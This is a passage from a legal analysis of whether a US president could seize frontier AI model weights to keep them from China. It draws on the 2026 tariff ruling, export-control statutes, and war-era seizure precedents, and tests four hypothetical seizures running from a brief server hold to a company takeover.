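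The Note compares recent measures with older ones taken under the same laws. Presidents once used these laws to pressure foreign governments in particular crises. Carter stopped buying Iranian oil to gain leverage over the hostages, Reagan embargoed Libyan oil over Libya's support for terrorism, and George H. W. Bush cut off trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. In 2018, by contrast, Trump put tariffs on steel and aluminium from all countries because he considered American production insufficient. The 2025 "reciprocal" tariffs, which covered nearly every trading partner, were meant to revive American manufacturing.

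The usual case for deferring to presidents in foreign affairs is that they have expertise, can keep secrets and can act quickly. The Note argues that these strengths matter little in rebuilding an industry, which takes years and benefits from open debate. Congress seems to have drawn the same distinction. In the twentieth century it gave presidents broad discretion over trade in wars, diplomatic crises and negotiations, but set tight conditions on measures to protect domestic producers. When President Nixon used a wartime trading law in 1971 to defend a 10 per cent surcharge on imports, Congress responded by narrowing that law and capping such surcharges.

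A weights seizure could fall on either side of this line. Taking custody of the weights for a few days while officials remove Chinese hackers from a network would resemble the older measures, because it responds to a particular foreign act and depends on speed and secrecy. Holding the weights for years to decide which American companies may use the model, or to build up a national AI industry, would be the kind of domestic restructuring the Note criticises. Both orders could have the same preamble, so a judge would have to look at what the order did.

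The Note overlooks that keeping a technology from an adversary can be both an urgent security task and a major intervention in the economy. Its examples are mostly about steel and tariffs, where the security case was already weak. It is less useful for a case in which the president is right about the hackers but still wants to keep the weights afterwards.

### The tariff ruling

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Trump's tariffs in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on February 20, 2026. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports in which foreigners have an interest, and Trump had interpreted that word as permission to tax such imports from any country, at any rate, for any length of time.

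The six justices in the majority agreed on the result but not on all the reasons. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that "regulate" does not ordinarily mean "tax", and that Congress names tariffs when it wants to allow them. The other five joined that part. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part that relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), only the parts with majority support bind later courts.

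| Justices | Does IEEPA authorise tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | No | Applied it to tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | Found it unnecessary |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | Would exempt foreign affairs |

The government had asked for two exceptions to the doctrine. The first was for emergency laws, which Congress writes broadly because it can't foresee every crisis. Roberts rejected this exception, quoting Justice Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in force, including the one Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran.

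The second was for foreign affairs. Roberts accepted that presidents have some independent power there and that Congress may want to give them flexibility. But the Constitution gives the tariff power to "Congress alone", even though tariffs obviously affect other countries, so he would not expect Congress to delegate it in vague language. He left open the answer for other powers that affect foreign affairs.

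### From imports to exports

The reasoning about Congress applies at least partly to exports, because the same clause of the Constitution covers both imports and exports. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) proposes a test drawn from Gorsuch's opinion, which is whether the president has any power left if the statute does not authorize the action. The government admitted that he had none over tariffs in peacetime. Del Terzo thinks the same is true of an order that stops a private company from selling civilian technology abroad.

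The reasoning about taxes does not apply to an export ban, which raises no money. IEEPA also expressly lets a president "prevent or prohibit" exports of property in which foreigners have an interest. Presidents have long controlled exports under statutes. After an earlier export law expired in 2001, they used IEEPA to keep the controls in place for 17 years, until Congress replaced that arrangement with ECRA. A transfer ban on weights therefore has much better statutory support than Trump's tariffs had.

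Del Terzo sees more risk in broad controls on civilian products, because ECRA's "foreign policy" purpose is so open-ended. Controls on military technology are safer because the president has his own powers over defence. A frontier model may be both a commercial product and a tool for breaking into networks, so the government would do best to rely on the model's military uses.

Seizing weights is different from controlling their export. In the tariff case, the majority asked why IEEPA's list of nine verbs did not include tariffs. A judge could likewise ask why a law that controls the export of weights does not mention taking them from an owner who is not exporting anything.

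### Kavanaugh's exemption

Justice Kavanaugh's dissent contains the strongest judicial argument for reading security statutes broadly. He wrote that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign-affairs statute. The doctrine rests partly on the worry that Congress might hand over its lawmaking power, and the Court has worried less about that in foreign affairs, as in *Curtiss-Wright*. It also rests on an assumption about what Congress meant, and Kavanaugh thinks Congress usually means to give presidents room to protect the country.

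Kavanaugh's best example is *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the September 11 attacks, Congress authorised "necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible. The law did not mention detention, yet the Court held that it allowed the military to detain an American citizen who had fought with the Taliban. Kavanaugh argued that the result would have been different if the Court had required clearer wording from Congress.

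Gorsuch answered that in *Hamdi* the president was also using his own power as commander in chief. He thought the doctrine may have less force where the powers of Congress and the president overlap, but that a foreign-policy purpose alone is not enough to weaken it. Otherwise the exemption could cover rules on climate change and pandemics, since both cross borders. Kavanaugh replied that the president's "independent" powers have no settled definition, so Gorsuch's test would cause confusion.

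Both have a point, but Gorsuch's test is more useful for weights because it distinguishes theft from sale. Even he might relax the doctrine for an order that interrupted a foreign intrusion, but he would probably apply it in full to an order that stopped a sale.

Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the doctrine in foreign affairs: the three dissenters and the three who did not use it. Dreeben (2026), in *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs*, also treats the question as open. A president defending a seizure under, say, ECRA's enforcement clause could therefore hope to avoid the doctrine. He would still have to win on an ordinary reading of the clause, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson voted against the tariffs on that kind of reading.

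The exemption would not help a president who had no statute to rely on, because Kavanaugh was explaining how to read statutes. He also accepted that the Court enforces narrow limits when Congress sets them.

### Facts, statutes and power

The Supreme Court deferred heavily to the government's factual judgments in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), when it unanimously upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app for spying because China had better ways to get the same information. The justices gave "substantial respect" to the government's judgment that China might still use it. They decided the case on the public record, without relying on the classified evidence the government had filed.

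A president seizing weights would cite this ruling to argue that he can act before the weights are stolen. But the TikTok case was about whether an act of Congress violated free speech, so the Court didn't have to decide what a president could do alone. Del Terzo treats the app's history as an example of the system working properly, since judges rejected Trump's attempt to ban it under IEEPA, Congress then passed a specific law, and the Supreme Court upheld that law.

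Courts limit their deference on facts even in wartime. In *Hamdi* the Court also held that the detained citizen must have a fair chance to dispute the government's evidence. In 2025, the administration used an eighteenth-century law to deport alleged members of a Venezuelan gang. The justices did not decide whether the gang had invaded the country but, as Evans recounts, they ruled that about 24 hours' notice of deportation was too little. A developer could likewise expect a hearing, perhaps after the seizure if officers had to act at once.

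Judges have become less deferential about the meaning of statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told them to use their own judgment instead of accepting an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Foreign affairs may still call for a more generous reading, but the justices disagreed about this in the tariff case.

The steel case and *Medellín* are the clearest guides to how courts decide whether a president has a power. In both, the Court ruled against the president without rejecting his explanation of why the country needed the order.

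These questions can overlap. If a court held that a president may seize property without a statute to stop an imminent attack, and then accepted whatever he said about the attack, he would in effect decide whether he had the power. A careful court could avoid this by accepting his evidence that hackers were in the network while deciding for itself whether copying a file counts as an attack. Dreeben sees a similar danger in the word "wartime". All the justices treated the tariffs as peacetime measures, and a president might claim more power by calling some looser conflict a war.

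### How a judge might spot a pretext

A president might also seize weights for reasons that have little to do with China, such as punishing a critic or getting a model on better terms. Judges rarely call a security claim false. Dreeben suggests that they instead express their doubts by demanding clearer authority from Congress.

The terms of the order are probably the best evidence of the government's aim. Evans imagines sanctions on Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, that end once it encrypts American data. Huawei can easily comply and keep competing, so the aim is evidently security. If the government made Huawei give an American firm a share of its profits but no control over its data, the aim would more likely be to help that firm. By the same logic, a security aim would look genuine if the order returned the weights once the developer had secured its network, but not if it returned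 them in exchange for shares in the company or for dropping limits on military use.

A judge could also ask who wanted the measure. Biden blocked the Nippon Steel deal after the security review ended without a clear conclusion, and he reportedly sided with political advisers over his national security adviser and his secretaries of state and defence. In 2018 the Defense Department disagreed with the finding that steel imports threatened its supplies. The Note cites both episodes as evidence that domestic politics drove the decisions. A court would have reason to be suspicious of a weights seizure that the intelligence agencies had not asked for or had advised against.

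It also matters whether the remedy fits the danger. The Note points out that the 2025 tariff rates were nearly four times what the administration's own formula seemed to support. A seizure would look similarly ill-matched to the danger if it covered one developer but ignored rivals with equally capable and worse-protected models, or if officials left copies on the network that the hackers had entered. Public statements, like the defence secretary's celebration of the June 2026 order, could add to doubts about the seizure.

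The Supreme Court has occasionally questioned whether the government's stated reason was its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it blocked a citizenship question on the census because the evidence showed that the commerce secretary's stated reason was contrived. A year earlier, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, it had upheld restrictions on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite Trump's hostile remarks about Muslims, because the policy had a plausible security purpose. Courts would probably treat a seizure of model weights more like the travel restrictions if the government could show a real intrusion, since officials can have both a political motive and a good security reason.

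The census case also depended on a statute that governs federal agencies but not the president. A developer might therefore do better to argue first that the president had no power to take the weights, because it could win that argument without proving anything about his motives.

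## Which kinds of weight seizure would the foreign-affairs argument support?

The foreign-affairs argument would support holding an AI developer's servers for a day or two while agents stop a theft in progress. It would also support forbidding a transfer to China, though Congress has already given the president most of that power. It would not support using an owner's poor security as grounds to hold weights indefinitely, and it would give even less support to taking over the company.

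In each of the four hypothetical cases below, the president's stated reason is to keep the weights from China. The cases differ in what the government does to the developer.

### What it takes to keep a file from China

To keep weights from China, the government has to guard them against theft and forbid their owner to send them there. Taking possession of the weights would also let the government, if it had enough chips, run the model, choose who else may use it, retrain it or study how it works. None of those powers stops a Chinese spy from copying the file. A president who seizes weights to prevent a transfer therefore needs a reason other than the danger from China for the government to gain the use of the model.

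Case law gives some support to the distinction between denying property to an enemy and using it. In *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952), which concerned oil terminals that the army blew up in Manila, the Supreme Court majority stressed that the army had "destroyed, not appropriated" them. Justices Black and Douglas dissented because they thought the owners deserved payment, but Douglas wrote, in a dissent that Black joined, that he had "no doubt" the army could choose the terminals for destruction. Six months earlier, both had voted against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Their votes are consistent if destroying property to keep it from an enemy differs from taking it over to run it. The immediate threat could also explain the difference, since Japanese troops were entering Manila and no enemy was approaching the steel mills.

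The closest precedent for a protective seizure is an older Supreme Court case, *Mitchell v. Harmony*, which arose from the Mexican War. Manuel Harmony, a New York merchant, was following the American army through northern Mexico and trading with official permission. In February 1847, as the troops prepared to march 300 miles to the city of Chihuahua, Harmony decided to go no further. The commander had Lieutenant Colonel David Mitchell force him to come along with his wagons, mules and goods. The army used the wagons and mules in battle and lost most of the mules. When it withdrew from the city, Harmony had to leave his goods behind, and the Mexican authorities confiscated them. He sued Mitchell, and a jury awarded him more than $90,000.

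Mitchell argued in part that the army had taken the goods to keep them from the enemy. The Court agreed that officers may take private property for that purpose, but only if the danger is "immediate and impending" and the civil authorities would act too late. The officer has to prove the emergency, and an honest belief in the danger is not enough. He may rely on reasonable information that later turns out to be false. Mitchell lost because nothing had threatened the camp, and the army had taken the property to help its own expedition.

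*Mitchell* concerned an officer's liability for damages during a declared war, so it doesn't define a president's peacetime powers. But Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that an officer's distance from home could not increase his power over a citizen's property, so a president could hardly claim more power over a data centre in Virginia than the officer had over wagons in Mexico.

| Hypothetical case | Likely Jackson category | Nearest precedent | What the government must prove | Narrower tool |
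|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Holding servers for 48 hours during a theft | Highest with a warrant, middle without one | *Mitchell v. Harmony* | Hackers are copying the weights, and a judge could not act in time | The owner's consent, or a search warrant |
| 2. Seizing weights before a lawful licence or publication | Lowest | *Little v. Barreme* | The owner has a definite plan and would defy a ban | An export licence requirement |
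| 3. Indefinite custody because of weak security | Lowest | The steel seizure | A specific threat exists that only government custody can stop | Compulsory security standards |
| 4. Taking over the company, its staff and its training | Lowest | The steel seizure | Running the company is necessary to keep its weights from China | Staff vetting, contract terms and prosecution |

### Hypothetical case 1: agents interrupt a theft and hold the servers for 48 hours

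FBI agents discover that Chinese hackers are copying a developer's weights from its servers. The agents disconnect the servers from the internet, keep everyone else away from them, and return them two days later.

The agents should first call the company, since a developer that learns of a theft in progress will usually disconnect the servers itself. They would need force only if nobody answered, they suspected an insider, or the managers refused to interrupt a profitable service.

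Even then, ordinary criminal procedure would probably be enough. Servers that hackers have broken into contain evidence of a crime, and the government can get a warrant for evidence held by someone it doesn't suspect. The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that a judge must issue a warrant if agents show probable cause, and that the judge can let them seize storage media or copy the data. Agents can give sworn testimony instead of a written statement when that is reasonable, and the judge can let them carry out the warrant at night.

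The hackers might finish copying the weights before the agents could reach a judge. The Fourth Amendment lets officers act without a warrant in such "exigent circumstances", when an urgent need leaves no time to get one. In *Illinois v. McArthur* (2001), a police officer kept a man out of his trailer for about two hours while a colleague got a warrant, in case the man destroyed the marijuana inside. The Supreme Court approved because the police had probable cause and good reason to fear losing the evidence, did not search the home until the warrant arrived, and kept the man out no longer than they needed to.

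By the same reasoning, agents could disconnect the servers immediately and go to a judge afterwards, especially since hackers who notice them may erase the evidence. But *McArthur* wouldn't justify holding the servers for 48 hours without a warrant. The Court contrasted the case with an earlier one that officers had lost after holding a traveller's luggage for 90 minutes without acting diligently. A judge could probably consider a warrant for the servers within hours, and the agents would then hold them under that warrant for the rest of the 48 hours.

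Suppose instead that the agents had watched the hackers for three weeks before acting. In *Kentucky v. King* (2011), the Supreme Court held that police may rely on an emergency to act without a warrant unless they created it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to. Earlier time to get a warrant doesn't by itself defeat this exception. But the three-week delay would badly damage a claim of inherent power under *Mitchell*, because the government could hardly say that the civil authorities would have been too late.

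The government already goes to judges when it fights foreign intelligence services on American equipment. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had shut Russian military intelligence out of home and small-office routers in more than 23 states. The Russians had hijacked the routers to steal passwords, and the FBI, with a court's permission, sent commands that restored the routers' settings. It did not collect the contents of the owners' communications, and owners could undo the changes by pressing a reset button. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes an earlier operation, also approved by a judge, that broke up a network of more than 200,000 devices infected by hackers working for a Beijing company.

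A president's lawyers could answer that officials planned those operations in advance, whereas a theft of weights may leave them only minutes to act. They could also say that the government can ask for a warrant without conceding that the Constitution requires one. Both points are fair, but the operations show that the executive can disrupt a foreign intelligence service's work on private machines without claiming the foreign-affairs power or taking the machines. A Lawfare article argues that even search warrants provide too little judicial review of operations that delete code and data from people's devices.

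The president's best argument for inherent power is that interrupting the theft repels a foreign attack, which presidents have always been able to do without waiting for Congress. In 2009 the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative* said that existing statutes might authorise only modest responses to cyber threats, and pointed to the president's inherent powers as another source of authority. The developer's best answer is that a theft isn't an armed attack and that the government could have gone to a judge. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Waxman argues that cyberattacks are rarely exercises of war powers, and that presidents' freedom in this area often comes from Congress's permission or acquiescence. Waxman is discussing cyberattacks by the US government, but the same caution should apply when a president calls a foreign break-in an act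 of war.

A court should uphold the 48-hour hold if the agents can show that an intrusion was under way and that they sought a warrant promptly. The foreign-affairs argument would add little. It might persuade a judge to accept the intelligence agencies' account of who the hackers were, or to excuse a few extra hours if the military had found the hackers first. It wouldn't entitle the government to a copy of the weights. The agents need the access logs and whatever software the hackers left behind, so a careful warrant would exclude the weight file unless it was itself evidence.

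### Hypothetical case 2: a company plans to license or publish its weights

A struggling American developer has a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The developer plans to license the weights to a Chinese company or publish them for anyone to download. No rule forbids either plan. The day before the release, federal officers seize the weights.

The facts here favour the president more than they favoured Truman. The licence would be a transaction with a foreign buyer, and the order would be meant to limit a foreign state's military strength, much as the arms embargo in *Curtiss-Wright* was meant to affect a war in South America. Publication is also irreversible. In *Mitchell*, the Supreme Court wrote that the army would have been "fully justified" in holding Harmony's goods if it had shown that he was preparing to leave and trade illegally with the enemy.

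But this developer's plan is lawful, so the president should first make it unlawful. For the Chinese deal, the Commerce Department can do that within a day by requiring an export licence. A president who takes the weights without doing this first would be in a position like John Adams's in *Little v. Barreme*, where the navy had seized a ship that Congress had not allowed it to seize.

Congress has provided for a seizure if the owner tries to send the weights abroad despite the ban. A 1917 law, found in the U.S. Code under *Illegal exportation of war materials* and extended to technology in 1997, lets the commerce secretary seize technology that someone intends to export illegally. It also lets the president use "land or naval forces" to carry out the law. A president with evidence that the owner intends to defy the ban could therefore cite a statute instead of relying on the Constitution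 alone.

Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) allows the bureau's officers to seize intangible property and to act at storage facilities as well as ports, but they need probable cause to believe that the property is subject to forfeiture, and the Fourth Amendment still applies. To keep what it has seized, the government must follow the ordinary civil forfeiture procedure under ECRA's enforcement section (U.S. Code, *Enforcement*). The owner can contest the forfeiture in court, and the government can take ownership of the copy only after proving a violation.

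Publication is harder to stop. The developer would argue that the exemption for published technology allows it to publish the weights, so Commerce might have to change the regulation first. The developer would also raise the First Amendment, because courts are very reluctant to let the government stop publication in advance. A judge might give weights less protection than an article because nobody can read them, but seizing them to prevent publication would face the same First Amendment objection as banning their publication.

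An injunction would be a narrower remedy than seizure. In 1979, when The Progressive magazine planned to print an article about how hydrogen bombs work, the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act and got a preliminary injunction against publication. It dropped the case after others published similar information. To get a similar order against an AI developer, the government would need a law that covered model weights. An injunction would also let the developer argue its case while it still had its model.

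The foreign-affairs argument supports a ban on the Chinese licence, but Commerce can impose that ban without relying on the argument. It doesn't justify seizing the weights from an owner who would obey the ban. It might help the government if a developer announced that it would publish the weights within the hour and no existing rule clearly applied. A court could then find that a hold of a few hours fell within Jackson's middle category, provided the government used those hours to find a judge. The government would also have to show what the model could do for China that models already available there could not, because otherwise the hold would achieve nothing.

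### Hypothetical case 3: the government takes indefinite custody because security is weak

Inspectors find that a developer keeps a frontier model on a badly protected network, but they find no intruder. The president orders officers to move the weights to a federal building until further notice and delete the company's copies.

This case has the strongest reply to the argument from fit, which is that only custody can stop a determined intelligence service or an insider. A security rule works only if the company follows it. AI developers are often young companies with little experience of sophisticated espionage, as Lohn told Congress's commission on China, and many depend on giving very many people access to their technology. An insider already has access, and nobody may notice that a copy has been stolen. The *Mitchell* test, which requires an immediate danger, suits wagons that an approaching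 army might capture. If the government has to wait for proof of such a danger to a weight file, the file may already be in China by the time it has that proof.

Much of this is true, and it is a good reason to make security compulsory. It is a weaker reason for the government to take custody of the weights, because the government also has insiders and also gets hacked. The president would have to prove that the weights would be safer in federal custody.

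The government could also guard the weights without gaining the use of them. For example, copying them off the company's servers could require two keys, one held by the company and the other by a federal officer. An engineer bribed by China could not remove the weights alone, the officer's key would not let the government run the model, and the company would go on serving its customers. If the company refused, the president would still need legal authority to impose this system, but it fits the stated purpose much better than federal custody does. The best foreign hackers might get around the two keys, but hackers that good would also threaten weights held in a federal building.

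Custody would also force the government to make decisions unrelated to spying. A model that serves millions of people has to run on many machines at once, so locking the weights in a vault would stop the service. If officers kept it running, they would have to make the company's business decisions, such as who may use the model and on what terms.

The lack of a time limit further weakens the president's argument. A court might accept that Congress has never addressed a theft that is about to happen, but weak security is a continuing condition that Congress has time to address by law. Temporary measures also tend to last. West (2021), in *Building Cyber Walls*, counted 35 declared national emergencies still in force, many of them connected with terrorism, averaging nearly ten years in length. In the merchant's case, *Harmony v. Mitchell* (1850), the Circuit Court for the Southern District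 of New York required a danger that was "immediate and urgent, not contingent or remote". The danger that someone might one day break into a network is contingent almost by definition.

Several measures are milder than seizure. Lohn recommends specific federal security standards for companies large enough to afford them, and points to a California law that identifies such companies by their computing budgets and annual revenue of $500 million. Lohn also suggests that Congress demand proof of good security before it helps AI developers with energy, finance or construction. Export law can deal with some of the insider risk, because giving a foreign employee the weights themselves is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order. Commerce could require a licence before that employee handled them. An American recruited by China would need no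 licence, so the company would also have to vet its staff.

A court should reject indefinite custody of the weights and place it in Jackson's lowest category, with Truman's seizure. The president would have a much stronger case if he produced intelligence that China was about to break into this particular company, limited custody to 30 days, and sent Congress a bill on the first day. A short order of the kind Justice Frankfurter left open might reach the middle category, although the company could still argue that posting a federal guard and taking the weights offline would have been enough.

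### Hypothetical case 4: the government takes over the company

On the same evidence of weak security, the president puts a federal official in charge of the developer. The official controls the developer's data centres, directs its staff and decides which models it trains next.

The president's lawyers would argue that protecting one weight file achieves little if spies can still take the company's know-how, and that managers who have ignored every warning can't be trusted to protect the next model either. *The Rogue Private Company and National Defense Emergencies* (Small, 2025) offers some support for this kind of government action. Small worries that the United States depends on private companies for defence technology, citing SpaceX's conduct in Ukraine, and considers the executive the branch best equipped to handle such a company in an emergency.

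But Small wants Congress to authorise the president to act, by adding carefully limited powers to IEEPA. Small recognises a tension between emergency action and the separation of powers, and would resolve it with a statute. The proposal therefore supports asking Congress for a takeover law better than it supports acting without one.

The argument from fit is strongest against a takeover. Nobody can send China the weights of a model that hasn't been trained, so control over future training doesn't prevent the transfer of any existing weights. It does let the government choose what the company makes. A takeover could improve security on future models, but so could rules on who handles the weights and where, and those rules wouldn't require the government to decide what the models are for. A takeover might also drive out engineers, whose know-how would then be less protected than before.

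Truman's seizure of the steel mills is an almost exact precedent, though it was milder in one respect. His commerce secretary left the companies' presidents in charge of the mills and wanted them to keep making steel, whereas here the official would choose what the company makes. If the government's real aim is to build better models than China's, the seizure is industrial policy. Courts would defer less to the president on that, and Congress would have to fund it.

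A court should put the takeover in Jackson's lowest category and strike it down, even if it accepts all the government's claims about Chinese espionage. To win, the government would have to show how each power it took helped keep weights from China, and it could not show this for the power to direct the company's research. Without a takeover, the government could still vet staff who work on defence contracts, write security terms into those contracts, and prosecute people who steal trade secrets.

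The case is harder if a company's chief executive secretly works for China. Security rules would help little, because the person responsible for following them would be the thief. Agents could still arrest the executive and get a warrant for the servers. If the government sued to forfeit property involved in the crime, a federal judge could appoint a receiver to look after it during the case. The receiver would answer to the judge, and the president would have no say over what the company trained next.
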